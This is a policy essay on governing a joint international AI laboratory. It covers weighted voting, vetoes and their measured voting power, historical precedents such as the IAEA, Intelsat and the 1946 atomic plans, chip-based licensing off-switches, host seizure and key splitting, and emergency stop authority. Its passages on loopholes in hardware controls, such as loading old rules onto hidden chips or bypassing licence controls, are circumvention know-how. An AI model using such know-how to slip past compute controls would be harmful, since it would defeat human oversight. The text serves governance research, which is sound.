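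The best-known case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where changing the charter or the allocation of votes takes an 85% majority. Members' votes depend mainly on the size and openness of their economies. The United States is the only member with more than 15% of the votes, so only it can block these changes alone. Forethought notes that efforts to give China a larger share have stalled because of this rule. The threshold therefore protects the existing distribution of power as well as the institution. An AI laboratory that allocated votes by computing power might also struggle to reallocate them if another country overtook the original leaders.

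ITER is closer to a joint laboratory, since its members are building something dangerous and expensive together. They must agree unanimously on matters such as the budget, new members and the choice of Director-General. On most other questions, the treaty text in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts* requires members to try to reach consensus and then vote, with weights that reflect their contributions. Europe has 45.6% of the votes and the other six members have about 9.1% each. Under a simple majority rule, Europe would need only one partner to win a vote, while all six other members would have to unite to outvote it. Under a two-thirds rule, Europe would need three partners but could block any proposal by itself.

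Under the agreement's separate rule for safety, decisions related to Article 14 need the host's consent. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) lists that article as covering public health and safety, and the copy published by the University of Oslo names Euratom, the European atomic energy body, as the host. This rule makes sense for a fusion reactor because people living nearby would suffer first from an accident. An AI accident might harm people on another continent just as quickly, so the host of an AI laboratory would have a weaker claim to a veto. The host also should not be able to block a safety measure that the rest of the board wants to impose.

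Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought takes as its model for an AGI project, lowered its voting threshold for some decisions after a delay. Under its interim rules, in force from 1964 to 1973, members first sought unanimity on 14 kinds of important decision. If that failed, a proposal needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and satellite launches, and the United States could reach that without any European support.

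The falling threshold stopped the Europeans from blocking a launch indefinitely but gave them two months to negotiate. A joint laboratory could use the same rule for ordinary business, such as choosing a supplier. The rule would be dangerous for training runs, because supporters could wait until they no longer needed the votes of states that had doubts about safety.

The United States held at least 50.5% of Intelsat's votes throughout the interim period. Forethought's plan would give it 52% of the votes in the AI laboratory, enough to decide every ordinary question alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds vote, including choosing the company that builds the models, deploying a model and amending the treaty. Starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, although all development would have to follow a safety policy that needed a two-thirds vote.

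Even the two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States. If companies, which get no votes, bought all the shares open to later investors, the United States would hold 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds. In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of six of the nine founding members, which would prevent the United States from deciding alone. The draft treaty in the same work omits this condition, so the United States could then release a model or rewrite the treaty without the agreement of any ally.

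SCSP, an American think tank, proposes voting weights based on the AI industry. States would have twice as many votes in total as companies and other non-state members. Each state's share would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it had, with a minimum of one vote, so a government could gain influence by encouraging a large company to split in two. If a decision needed two thirds of all the votes, the states could pass it without the non-state members only if every state agreed.

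Some organisations limit the power of their largest members. To pass most laws proposed by the European Commission, the Council of the EU needs support from 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Under the population threshold alone, the three largest countries could block a law together, so the rules require at least four countries to block one.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, protects groups of countries instead. Its 36-member Council has chambers for four large consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, four large investors in mining, four exporters and 24 developing countries. An important decision needs two thirds of the whole Council and at least a tie in every chamber. Three of the four investors can therefore block a proposal that the other 33 members support, but one investor can't block it alone.

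A joint AI laboratory could have separate chambers for advanced AI states, chip suppliers and everyone else. The most dangerous projects would then need support from each chamber, so no bloc could approve one just by having enough members. But it can be hard to satisfy a powerful country this way. By Forethought's account, the United States wanted weighted votes in the Seabed Authority and refused to join.

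## Should states with advanced AI programmes have a veto?

A veto would let a single state block a decision, whereas the Seabed Authority's chambers give that power to groups of states with a common interest. The states most likely to hold a veto in a joint AI laboratory are the United States and China, the only two countries that clearly build frontier models.

A published summary of the joint-laboratory paper by Cass-Beggs and colleagues covers governance, security and emergency planning but does not mention a veto. In CIGI's 2024 design, the agency can block a project by withholding its recommendation. Giving individual governments that power would depart from the IAEA model, in which no state can defeat a proposal alone.

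### Would they join without one?

The practical argument for a veto is that the laboratory may need the leading AI states more than they need the laboratory. The founders of the United Nations faced the same problem in San Francisco in 1945. Smaller countries, led by Australia, tried to narrow the veto that the great powers wanted in the Security Council. They gave way after Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told them that they could defeat the veto but would destroy the Charter by doing so, and tore up a copy in front of them.

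The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA in 1957 without vetoes. They risked little, because the agency did not police their weapons programmes and had to refer serious cases to the Security Council, where both could veto any punishment. A laboratory with a monopoly on frontier training would have far more power over its strongest members, so they would probably bargain harder.

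*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reaches a similar conclusion about AI chips whose rules governments would set together. A majority could turn those rules against one country, so any major state would have a strong incentive to negotiate for its signature to be required for any rule change.

China might care more about a formal veto than the United States would. The United States and its treaty allies had 13 votes on the IAEA's board in June 2025, enough to block a proposal under a two-thirds rule without a veto. Only one other country voted with China and Russia on Iran that month. China might therefore see a charter without vetoes as hostile, even if the United States saw it as neutral.

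A nuclear-armed government that thought a training run threatened its survival might try to stop it by sabotage or force. A formal veto would give that government a peaceful way to object.

### Whose consent should count?

The moral argument for a veto is that nobody should do extremely dangerous work without the consent of those it could harm. *International Security Applications* suggests that a veto for every major stakeholder might be justified because AI development could have global and even existential consequences.

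This argument doesn't favour advanced states in particular, though. An engineered pathogen could kill people in Bangladesh as easily as in California, so requiring consent from everyone at risk would give every country a veto. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) take this logic further in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They want people exposed to military and surveillance uses of AI, including communities under surveillance and people in regions where armies deploy autonomous weapons, to hold binding vetoes over those uses. They are writing about universities, funders and research partnerships, but their reasoning applies to an international laboratory too.

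They also argue that when many institutions share responsibility, each can blame the others. In their illustrative model, a chain of six institutions can enforce only about 13% of the total responsibility, compared with 100% once somebody holds a binding veto. The model assumes the 100% figure, so the comparison illustrates their concern but does not prove that a veto would fix the problem. The concern is reasonable for the 2024 CIGI design, which divides the work among five bodies.

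Giving a veto only to states with advanced AI programmes needs a different justification, namely that they could leave and race ahead by themselves. If the board outvoted the United States or China, either could respond by training a frontier model alone, which Bangladesh couldn't do. This is a good reason to give advanced states some protection, but doing so rewards them for being able to create the danger that the laboratory exists to prevent.

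### The plans of 1946

The closest historical precedent is the American attempt to put atomic energy under international ownership. In March 1946 the US government published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who chaired its panel of consultants. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas.

The consultants concluded that inspectors could not police countries that were free to compete in atomic energy. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Countries could carry out safer activities under licence. The authority would also do leading research so that its staff would know enough to recognise a new danger. Proposals for a joint AI laboratory reproduce much of this design, including licences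 for ordinary work and a shared institution for the most dangerous work.

The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would still have plants on theirs. The report relied on the warning that a seizure would give and left the question of punishment largely open.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, added punishments to it and demanded "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The permanent members would have kept their vetoes on every other subject. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the control system was working.

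The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with governments banning and destroying atomic weapons first, and it wanted to keep the veto. It had good reason to object to majority voting, because most UN members in 1946 leaned towards the United States and Moscow could expect to lose any vote on whether it had broken the rules. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's proposals in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its first bomb in 1949.

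The veto was probably not the only obstacle. Stalin's bomb programme was already under way, and he had other reasons to refuse, including the foreign inspectors and the American monopoly during the transition. But Baruch's demand gave the Soviet Union another reason to object and offered little in return. Acheson thought the clause was a mistake, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule.

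The AI laboratory has reason to treat findings and punishments separately. Its board can usefully decide by majority that the United States or China has broken the rules, as the IAEA's Board can. But if the laboratory insists that a majority can also punish either country, it could lose a member it needs over a power it might never be able to use.

### How much power does a veto give?

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a way to measure voting power that makes the effect of a veto easy to see. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) explains the method. Members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order, and the member whose vote turns a losing group into a winning one gets the credit. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it gets the credit.

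The five board members, A, B, C, D and E, can vote in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. If any three votes are enough to pass a decision, the third member to vote always casts the deciding vote. Each state comes third in 24 of the 120 orders, so each has 20% of the power.

Suppose A and B hold vetoes, so that a proposal needs both of them and at least one other state. C gets the credit only if A and B have voted and D and E haven't. A and B can come in either order before C, and D and E in either order after it, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 orders. C therefore gets the credit in 4 of the 120 possible orders, or 3.3%, and the same is true of D and E.

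A gets the credit whenever B and at least one other state have voted before it:

- If A votes third, it follows B and one of the other three states. There are three choices of state, two orders for the pair before A and two for the pair after it, which makes 12.
- If A votes fourth, it follows B and two of the others. There are three choices of pair and six orders for the three states before A, which makes 18.
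- If A votes last, the other four can come in any of 24 orders.

The total is 54 of the 120 orders, or 45%, and B has the same total. The counts sum to 120 (54 + 54 + 4 + 4 + 4).

The same method works for other numbers of vetoes. The last column of this table shows the share of the 32 possible combinations of yes and no votes that would approve a proposal, which is a rough measure of deadlock.

| States with a veto | Power of each veto holder | Power of each other state | Combinations that approve |
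|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 50% |
| One | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| Two | 45% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Three | 33.3% | 0% | 13% |
| All five | 20% | – | 3% |

If three states have vetoes, the other two, D and E, can never affect a result, because a proposal needs the support of all three veto holders and their three votes are enough to pass it.

Two members with vetoes would also dominate a board the size of the IAEA's. If 18 of 35 votes were enough to pass a decision, each veto holder would have 38.6% of the power and each of the other 33 members about 0.7%. If 24 votes were needed, each veto holder's share would fall to 28.7% and each other member's would rise to about 1.3%, still far less than the 2.9% each would have without vetoes.

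The Security Council is more unequal still. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) treats its voting rule as requiring yes votes from all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. It uses a different measure of power, the Banzhaf index, which counts the combinations of other members' votes in which one member's switch from no to yes would change the result. A permanent member can change the result in 848 combinations and an elected member in 84. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) points out that all ten elected members together have slightly less power than a single permanent member. The gap is even wider on the Shapley–Shubik index, which gives the ten elected members a combined share of less than 2% of the power.

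Vetoes also greatly reduce the number of ways to reach a decision. Only 2.6% of the possible combinations of votes in the Security Council would pass a resolution, compared with 30.4% if any nine votes were enough. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, calculate a figure of 13.2% for the EU Council, which has more members but no single-state veto on most laws. They found that different thresholds could raise it to 20.8% while changing each country's Shapley–Shubik index of voting power by less than 3.5% of its current value. The EU could therefore make laws easier to pass without much affecting who holds power. A board with vetoes has less room to do this, because changing the threshold doesn't help when a veto holder objects.

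These indices leave out politics. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* acknowledges that there is no reason to give all the credit to the last supporter needed. Using random orders also ignores alliances and rivalries. If A and B disagreed about every project, neither could get anything approved, even though the index gives each of them 45% of the power. The index is most useful for comparing rules before anyone knows how members will vote.

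### What could go wrong?

Vetoes create a danger of deadlock. If each veto holder objected to one proposal in five, independently of the others, 64% of proposals would avoid a veto with two holders, but only 33% would with five.

Sharing vetoes more widely makes deadlock more likely. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed a Security Council with 11 permanent members and 14 others. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) finds that power would have been less concentrated than it is now, even under a rule requiring all 11 permanent members and one other to approve. But if each of the 11 independently objected to one proposal in five, only 9% would get through. Giving vetoes to Britain, India and Brazil in response to complaints about privilege would make a laboratory fairer but much less able to act.

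Deadlock does most harm when a veto blocks a new safety rule, because everyone is then exposed to the risk that one member was willing to take. *International Security Applications* explains that when every government must sign a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant one determines how cautious the whole system is. Adding signatories tends to make the rules laxer, because the group is more likely to include a very risk-tolerant government.

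A veto can also let a state block decisions about its own conduct. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, 11 members of the Security Council voted to condemn the invasion, but Russia's vote alone defeated the resolution. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement. A general veto in the laboratory's charter would let a state with an advanced AI programme block a finding that its own companies had broken the rules.

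AI companies might have considerable influence over how their government used its veto. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI executives should not have veto power over efforts to shut down their work. A government that depended on its AI industry for tax revenue and military technology could give those executives a veto indirectly.

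Vetoes are also hard to remove. Changing the Security Council's voting rule requires the support of two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members, so each of the five can block the loss of its own veto. The UN enlarged the Council from 11 members to 15 in 1965, but the new members got no vetoes. Britain and France still have the vetoes they gained in 1945, while India, Germany and Japan have none. The ranking of AI powers could change much faster than the ranking of world powers has since 1945. If the laboratory's charter named permanent veto holders, a country that had fallen behind in AI might keep its veto for decades.

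The effect on states outside the club is more mixed. They benefit when a veto holder stops a project that would have endangered them, but lose when the veto holders agree to accept a risk on everyone's behalf or when one of them blocks a safety measure. On the five-member board, C, D and E can stop a project if all three refuse to support it, since A and B need one more vote. On a 35-member board with a simple majority, 18 of the other 33 states would have to do the same, which would be difficult if A and B were offering them money or access to models.

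A state with a veto could also demand unrelated concessions in return for its consent. If the laboratory needed China's approval for a vaccine project, China could ask the United States to end its chip controls. Some bargaining of this kind is normal and may help members reach a deal. It becomes dangerous when a state drops its objection to an unsafe project in return for a concession, because the project is still just as risky.

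### Weaker kinds of veto

Most of these problems come from a veto that covers everything and never expires. A charter could limit it in several ways.

**A veto over starting, but not stopping.** The United States and China could each veto a dangerous training run before it began, but neither could prevent the board from halting one. Risky actions would therefore be harder to approve than precautions. The charter would have to treat resuming a run, or enlarging or connecting a model, as a new start. Otherwise, a government could approve a small project and have no veto over what it became.

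A state could still misuse a veto over starting a project if work outside the laboratory continued. China, for example, could block an experiment in the laboratory and let a Chinese company carry it out. The charter could therefore bar any state that vetoed a project from allowing the same work at home. This condition would discourage vetoes in bad faith, and a government with a real safety concern would lose nothing by accepting it.

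A state could have a veto that only delays a project, like the House of Lords' power to hold up most British bills for about a year. The state could have 90 days to commission its own tests or propose a safer plan, which would protect it from a rushed decision. But supporters of a dangerous project could wait out the delay, as they could under Intelsat's falling threshold, so the delay should end in a new vote on the new evidence instead of automatic approval.

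A veto could require two objectors. Suppose there are five members, of which A, B and C are advanced states, and a proposal fails only if at least two of those three refuse to support it or fewer than three of the five members vote for it. A, B and C would then have 26.7% of the power each, while D and E would have 10% each. If A, B and C each held a full veto, D and E would have no power. The two-objector rule would prevent one eccentric government from stopping everything, but it needs at least three advanced states to work well. If the United States and China were the only two, both would have to object to use the veto, so neither could veto a proposal the other supported.

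A and B could hold vetoes that a supermajority of four votes could override. Either could then block a proposal alone if it had only three votes in favour, and the two together could still block any proposal.

| Rule on the five-member board | Power of A and B, each | Power of C, D and E, each | Combinations that approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes, no vetoes | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Vetoes that four votes override | 30% | 13.3% | 28% |
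| Full vetoes | 45% | 3.3% | 22% |

An override gives C, D and E four times as much power as they have under full vetoes, and A and B still have more than anyone else. But overriding an advanced state's objection to a dangerous experiment could drive that state out of the laboratory when its departure would do the most harm. Overrides make more sense for budgets, appointments and safety rules.

An outvoted state could also record its reasons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a council of advisers that would try to approve the panel's annual report by consensus and fall back on a two-thirds vote. Members who disagreed could add footnotes. A published dissent would warn outsiders and make it harder for supporters of a training run to claim later that nobody had seen the danger, though it wouldn't stop the run.

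Sahoo and colleagues would allow vetoes only when a case meets conditions set in advance, and would require a collective decision and a right of appeal. The laboratory's conditions might include a risk estimate above the agreed limit or a missing part of the safety case. Independent experts could check whether a state's objection met one of them. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of each Security Council veto. This makes the veto more embarrassing to use, but permanent members have continued to use it, so a duty to explain is probably too weak unless someone can reject a bad explanation.

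A sensible compromise would let advanced states veto the start of tier 3 training runs and the publication of model weights, but only for reasons listed in the charter. A state that used its veto would have to stop the same work at home. Halts, inspections and findings of wrongdoing would follow the ordinary voting rules. The vetoes would expire after perhaps five years unless two thirds of the board voted to renew them. The United States and China would probably resist the expiry date most, since they could no longer protect their position indefinitely. They might accept it more readily at the founding, when neither could be sure of still leading five years later.

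### A council of two

The AI proposal with the fullest set of vetoes is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The agreement would stop the development of superintelligence rather than move it into a joint laboratory, but it would also require the United States and China to trust one institution.

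Each country would hold a veto in the Executive Council and over decisions of the treaty's technical body. The commentary defends this as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities" and argues that a small group can change the rules faster than a large one. More countries could join the council later. Until then, the council could invite others to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they would have no vote. Council members would also fund the regular budget.

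The draft partly protects urgent precautions from deadlock. The technical body's urgent changes to the limits on training, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of banned research would last 30 days. After that, a single refusal in the council would end them. A month might be enough to deal with a newly discovered training method if the two governments spent that time examining the evidence, but it would only postpone the problem if one of them wanted the method for itself.

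The veto also affects inspections. The council must approve "challenge inspections", which follow up suspicions of cheating, by consensus. Taken literally, this would let either government block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A joint laboratory would do better to copy the convention's voting rule.

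MIRI's draft leaves each government free to use its own satellites and intelligence agencies, so if a state refused an inspection, a suspicious government could still gather evidence. The refusal might even serve as a warning. But the suspicious government would then have to act on secret evidence, which other countries would find harder to trust than an inspector's report.

Vetoes are perhaps easiest to justify in a council of two, because neither government could outvote the other anyway. They would become a problem as the council grew, because each new member would gain the same veto over the technical body's decisions. In a council of seven, any one government might be able to end any emergency measure after its first month.

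### Vetoes built into chips

A veto in a charter works only if members obey it. Several researchers have proposed building the veto into the hardware, so that a large training run could not physically begin without each government's approval.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes one way to do this. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a simple but essential part of the chip's work. A circuit would generate a random number, which the chip's owner would send to the authority in charge. The authority would return a licence matching that number, and the circuit would let the chip work for a limited time, after which the chip would stop unless it had a new licence. The chips would be off by default because a shutdown signal can't reliably reach a chip hidden in a shielded room with no internet connection.

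Several governments could share control of the licences. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that large training runs begin only after all the parties have approved them cryptographically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that particular kinds of run could need a signature from one or more authorities. It also suggests that licences could expire, so an authority could withdraw permission by refusing to renew them. A charter could require signatures from every government in a group or only from a majority, so the same technology could enforce a veto or a majority vote.

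A hardware veto would be much harder to evade than a legal one. If China objected to a run under an ordinary treaty, the other members could ignore the objection and start the run anyway. But if the chips needed China's signature, the other members would have to find different chips or break the security. A hardware veto would also do more harm if abused. A government that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could disable its rivals' computers by refusing to sign their licences, while its own kept running.

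*International Security Applications* tries to prevent this by setting different voting requirements for changing the rules and renewing them. Every approving government would have to sign a new set of rules, which might last three months. If they couldn't agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the existing rules. With five approving governments, one could block a change, but it would take three to shut the system down.

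The extension creates a loophole. If all five governments signed stricter rules after a safety scare, three of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and load those onto the chips in a hidden data centre. The chips could not detect that stricter rules existed. Checking remotely which rules each chip is running would help, but a government could claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. The proposal also discusses signing devices that keep a record and block approval of two conflicting sets of rules, though nobody has worked out the details.

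It also includes a promising idea for countries without advanced AI, which could share one approving signature and decide among themselves how to use it. On the laboratory's board, 40 such countries could hold a collective veto over the most dangerous projects, which they might exercise by a two-thirds vote. They could then refuse a risk that the United States and China had both accepted, without each needing its own veto.

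Another version would let a deadlock halt research but not everyday use. If the governments failed to agree, chips used to develop new AI would stop, while chips running existing services, such as those in hospitals, would fall back on basic rules that permitted ordinary work and blocked the development of new models. The fallback would make a veto less damaging and therefore less useful for blackmail, but it would be very difficult to build into the first generation of such chips.

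*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that there is no prototype of multi-government control over training runs. Engineers would have to decide how to store the signing keys and how to keep approvals from slowing the work. Governments would have to choose the signatories and decide what the chips should do when one of them doesn't reply. If silence counted as refusal, a change of government or a cyberattack on one ministry could stop the laboratory. If it counted as consent, anyone who wanted a dangerous run to go ahead would only have to keep one government from answering in time.

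## What would make the board's decisions hold?

The board's decisions would hold only if the outvoted states complied. Courts and police enforce a national parliament's laws, but the board of a joint laboratory would have no similar means of enforcement unless its members had designed the chips to require their approval. If 24 of 35 governors voted to delete a dangerous model and the country hosting the computers voted against, that country's soldiers could enter the building before the staff had finished deleting it.

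A state's decision to comply depends roughly on what it would gain by defying the board (*G*), the chance that others would notice (*p*), and what it would lose if they did (*L*). It has reason to comply when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If the chance of detection is 30%, for example, the loss has to be more than three times the gain. Detection matters when a state stays in the laboratory and cheats. If a state seized the laboratory or walked out, everyone would notice, so *p* would be close to 1 and only the gain and the loss would matter.

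### If the host country takes the laboratory

International organisations protect their buildings mainly through legal immunity. Under a 1946 convention, no government may search, confiscate or expropriate UN property, and the IAEA has a similar agreement. This immunity did not stop the Houthi authorities, who control Yemen's capital, from taking over the UN human rights office there in August 2024 and making the staff hand over documents and vehicles. Austria has little reason to raid the IAEA's offices in Vienna, but a laboratory holding the world's most capable AI would be a far more tempting target.

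Complete immunity could also make the laboratory less safe, because the laboratory could refuse to admit the host's safety inspectors after an accident. ITER avoids this by following French law on nuclear safety and licensing. In January 2022 the French regulator stopped ITER from welding its reactor vessel together until it answered questions about radiation shielding and other matters. An AI laboratory's charter could admit the host's inspectors but forbid them to copy or remove anything.

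The laboratory could also reduce what a host would gain from a seizure. It could divide its computers among several countries and divide custody of its models. To divide custody, it would encrypt each stored model and split the key into five parts, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any three parts would be enough to rebuild the key, but nobody could learn anything about it from only two.

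To compare these arrangements, suppose each host has a 2% chance of seizing its site in any year, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Computing lost if one host seizes its site | Yearly chance that seizures expose the model |
|---|---|---|
| One site | All | 2% |
| Five equal sites, each with a full copy | One fifth | 9.6% |
| Five equal sites, each with one part of the key | One fifth | 0.008% |

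Putting a full copy at every site protects the laboratory's ability to work but makes it almost five times as likely that some government will get the model. Dividing the key protects both that ability and the model. The figure for the divided key is too optimistic, though, because three allied hosts could act together. The laboratory would have to give the parts to countries that are unlikely to conspire.

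Divided custody also works best for a model in storage. Computers need the weights in usable form to train or run a model, so a host that seized the computers during a training run might still get the weights. Splitting a training run between continents usually slows it down, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

Good security against hackers can make a seizure harder to undo. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes cutting the data centres off from outside networks, so if a host seized one, the other members could not shut it down remotely. Chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed would help, but only after the current licence expired.

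The 2024 design by Cass-Beggs and colleagues refers to the laboratory's "only computing facility" and sets no rules on custody, immunity or what members should do after a seizure. The American plan of 1946 was more developed on this point, since it at least spread the dangerous plants among several countries. The charter could reasonably start with several sites and divided keys, though a host could still take the computers themselves.

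### What inspectors could not do in North Korea

A member that loses a vote can also leave. The IAEA's experience with North Korea shows that this can happen quickly, even when inspectors have done their job well.

North Korea accepted more extensive inspections in 1992. Inspectors soon found discrepancies that suggested undeclared plutonium, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. In February 1993 the government refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and on April 1 the Board found it non-compliant, as SIPRI's *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation* recounts. Between the refusal and the Board's finding, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the required three months' notice, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). It suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, and a 1994 deal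 froze its reactor.

The second crisis took less than three weeks. Between December 22 and 24, 2002, North Korea cut the agency's seals and disrupted its surveillance equipment, and on December 27 it ordered the inspectors out (Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). On January 6, 2003, the Board passed a resolution deploring these actions "in the strongest terms". Four days later North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT (Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*). It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

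The agency had detected the problem both times, so *p* was high enough. But North Korea wanted a bomb more than it feared the penalties. A longer notice period in the laboratory's charter would give the other members more time to negotiate, but a government ready to expel inspectors might not wait for the notice period to end.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran has remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) while keeping inspectors away from most of its nuclear sites. Israel attacked some of those sites on June 13, 2025, the day after the Board found Iran non-compliant, and the United States joined the attacks on June 22. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections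 could resume. On November 20 the Board passed a resolution requesting regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

The strikes had left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities unaffected, but the agency could inspect only the Bushehr nuclear power plant during the period covered by its June 2026 report. It could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had, or where it was. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors should normally check such material every month. By November 2026, they had been unable to keep track of it for about a year and a half, as four Western governments complained (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed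 nuclear sites*). Iran had also not told the agency exactly where its fourth enrichment plant was (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).

The four governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran replies that it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack again. It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants the agency to keep what it learns confidential. Iran may be using these arguments as an excuse, but a country that expects an attack has reason to worry about who will read an inspector's report.

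Inspectors of AI data centres would face the same problem. Their reports would show where a country kept its best chips and how it protected them, which would help a saboteur. The charter could forbid attacks on inspected sites, but a ban may not prevent them. The IAEA's members had declared in resolutions that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, yet the United States, which has had a seat on the Board since 1957, bombed three of Iran's sites. A powerful member can therefore undermine a board's decisions by using force on its own, even if it voted for them.

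### What follows for an AI agreement?

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) compares the IAEA with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both bodies can establish facts that governments trust, but they depend on the major powers to impose serious punishment. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked anything tougher in the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024, no official OPCW investigation followed.

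Wasil also uses the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to show that a change of government can undo an agreement. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the other parties still supported the deal. The joint laboratory could likewise lose its most important member after an election, without any dispute over safety.

Wasil still sees a use for such agreements. Compliance tends to rise and fall over decades, so in Wasil's view the aim should be to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, perhaps ten years or 50. This seems the right standard. If the board's decisions held for ten years and the laboratory used the time well, the agreement could be a success even if it later collapsed.

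A secret AI project might be harder to spot than an enrichment plant. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and, outside monitored facilities, clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips. Running at half their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 16 H100s would take four years to reach the training limit. But 10,000 hidden chips, about 4% of what China had in October 2025, would reach it in just over two days. Inspectors would have little chance of catching such a run in progress, so they would have to find the chips before it started.

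The draft combines several ways of finding them, including supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. This is stronger than relying on inspections alone, because a government that turned inspectors away would still have to hide its purchases and power consumption. It works less well for chips that a country bought before the treaty or makes itself.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the laboratory could make cheating harder. Rival countries would increase their investments in small steps, each waiting for the other to match it. The more a country contributed, the less likely it would be to have a project of similar size hidden elsewhere. If China had contributed 200,000 of its 231,000 chips, for example, a secret project using the other 31,000 would have needed more than six times as long as the laboratory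 for the same run. It could still have passed the 10²⁴ limit in about 18 hours. Large contributions would help the laboratory stay ahead, but would not show that everyone was obeying a low limit.

Contributions could also give members more to lose by leaving. If members kept their chips at sites in other countries and forfeited them if they left, *L* would rise with every investment. But the United States would probably hesitate to send a large share of its chips abroad. And if members could withhold contributions whenever they had concerns, a rich member could deprive the laboratory of money after losing a vote.

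The 2024 CIGI design would oblige states to cooperate fully with verification and to prevent unacceptable AI projects wherever they had effective control. Its agency would recommend penalties, and its council would decide on them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement still needs work. The proposals are fairly strong on how to detect a secret project, but much weaker on what to do if the cheat is the United States or China. They are weaker still on what to do when a state leaves openly and takes its researchers' knowledge with it.

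### Who could stop a run tonight?

Sometimes the board could not meet in time to stop a model, even if every member would agree to stop it. IAEA governors normally get three days' notice of a meeting. If the laboratory copied that rule, somebody else would need the power to stop a run for at least three days.

The joint-laboratory paper by Cass-Beggs and colleagues examines contingency measures for identifying and responding to possible global threats from advanced AI. A published summary gives no rule on who could order a stop, and the list of functions in their 2024 design doesn't include an emergency stop.

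*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, written by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, is far more specific. It would let any technical worker halt a run. It would also let the US president do so, because political leaders might hear first of a danger outside the building, such as a rival government preparing to attack. The president would have to send the order to a designated person on site. The plan is modelled on the American system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, that system cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Officials still practise delivering them in under ten minutes.

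A joint laboratory would have no president. An illustrative procedure for a board of 35 might look like this:

| Who can stop the run | Who reviews the stop | Deadline for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Any researcher | Safety officer on duty | 1 hour |
| Safety officer on duty | Director and head of safety together | 24 hours |
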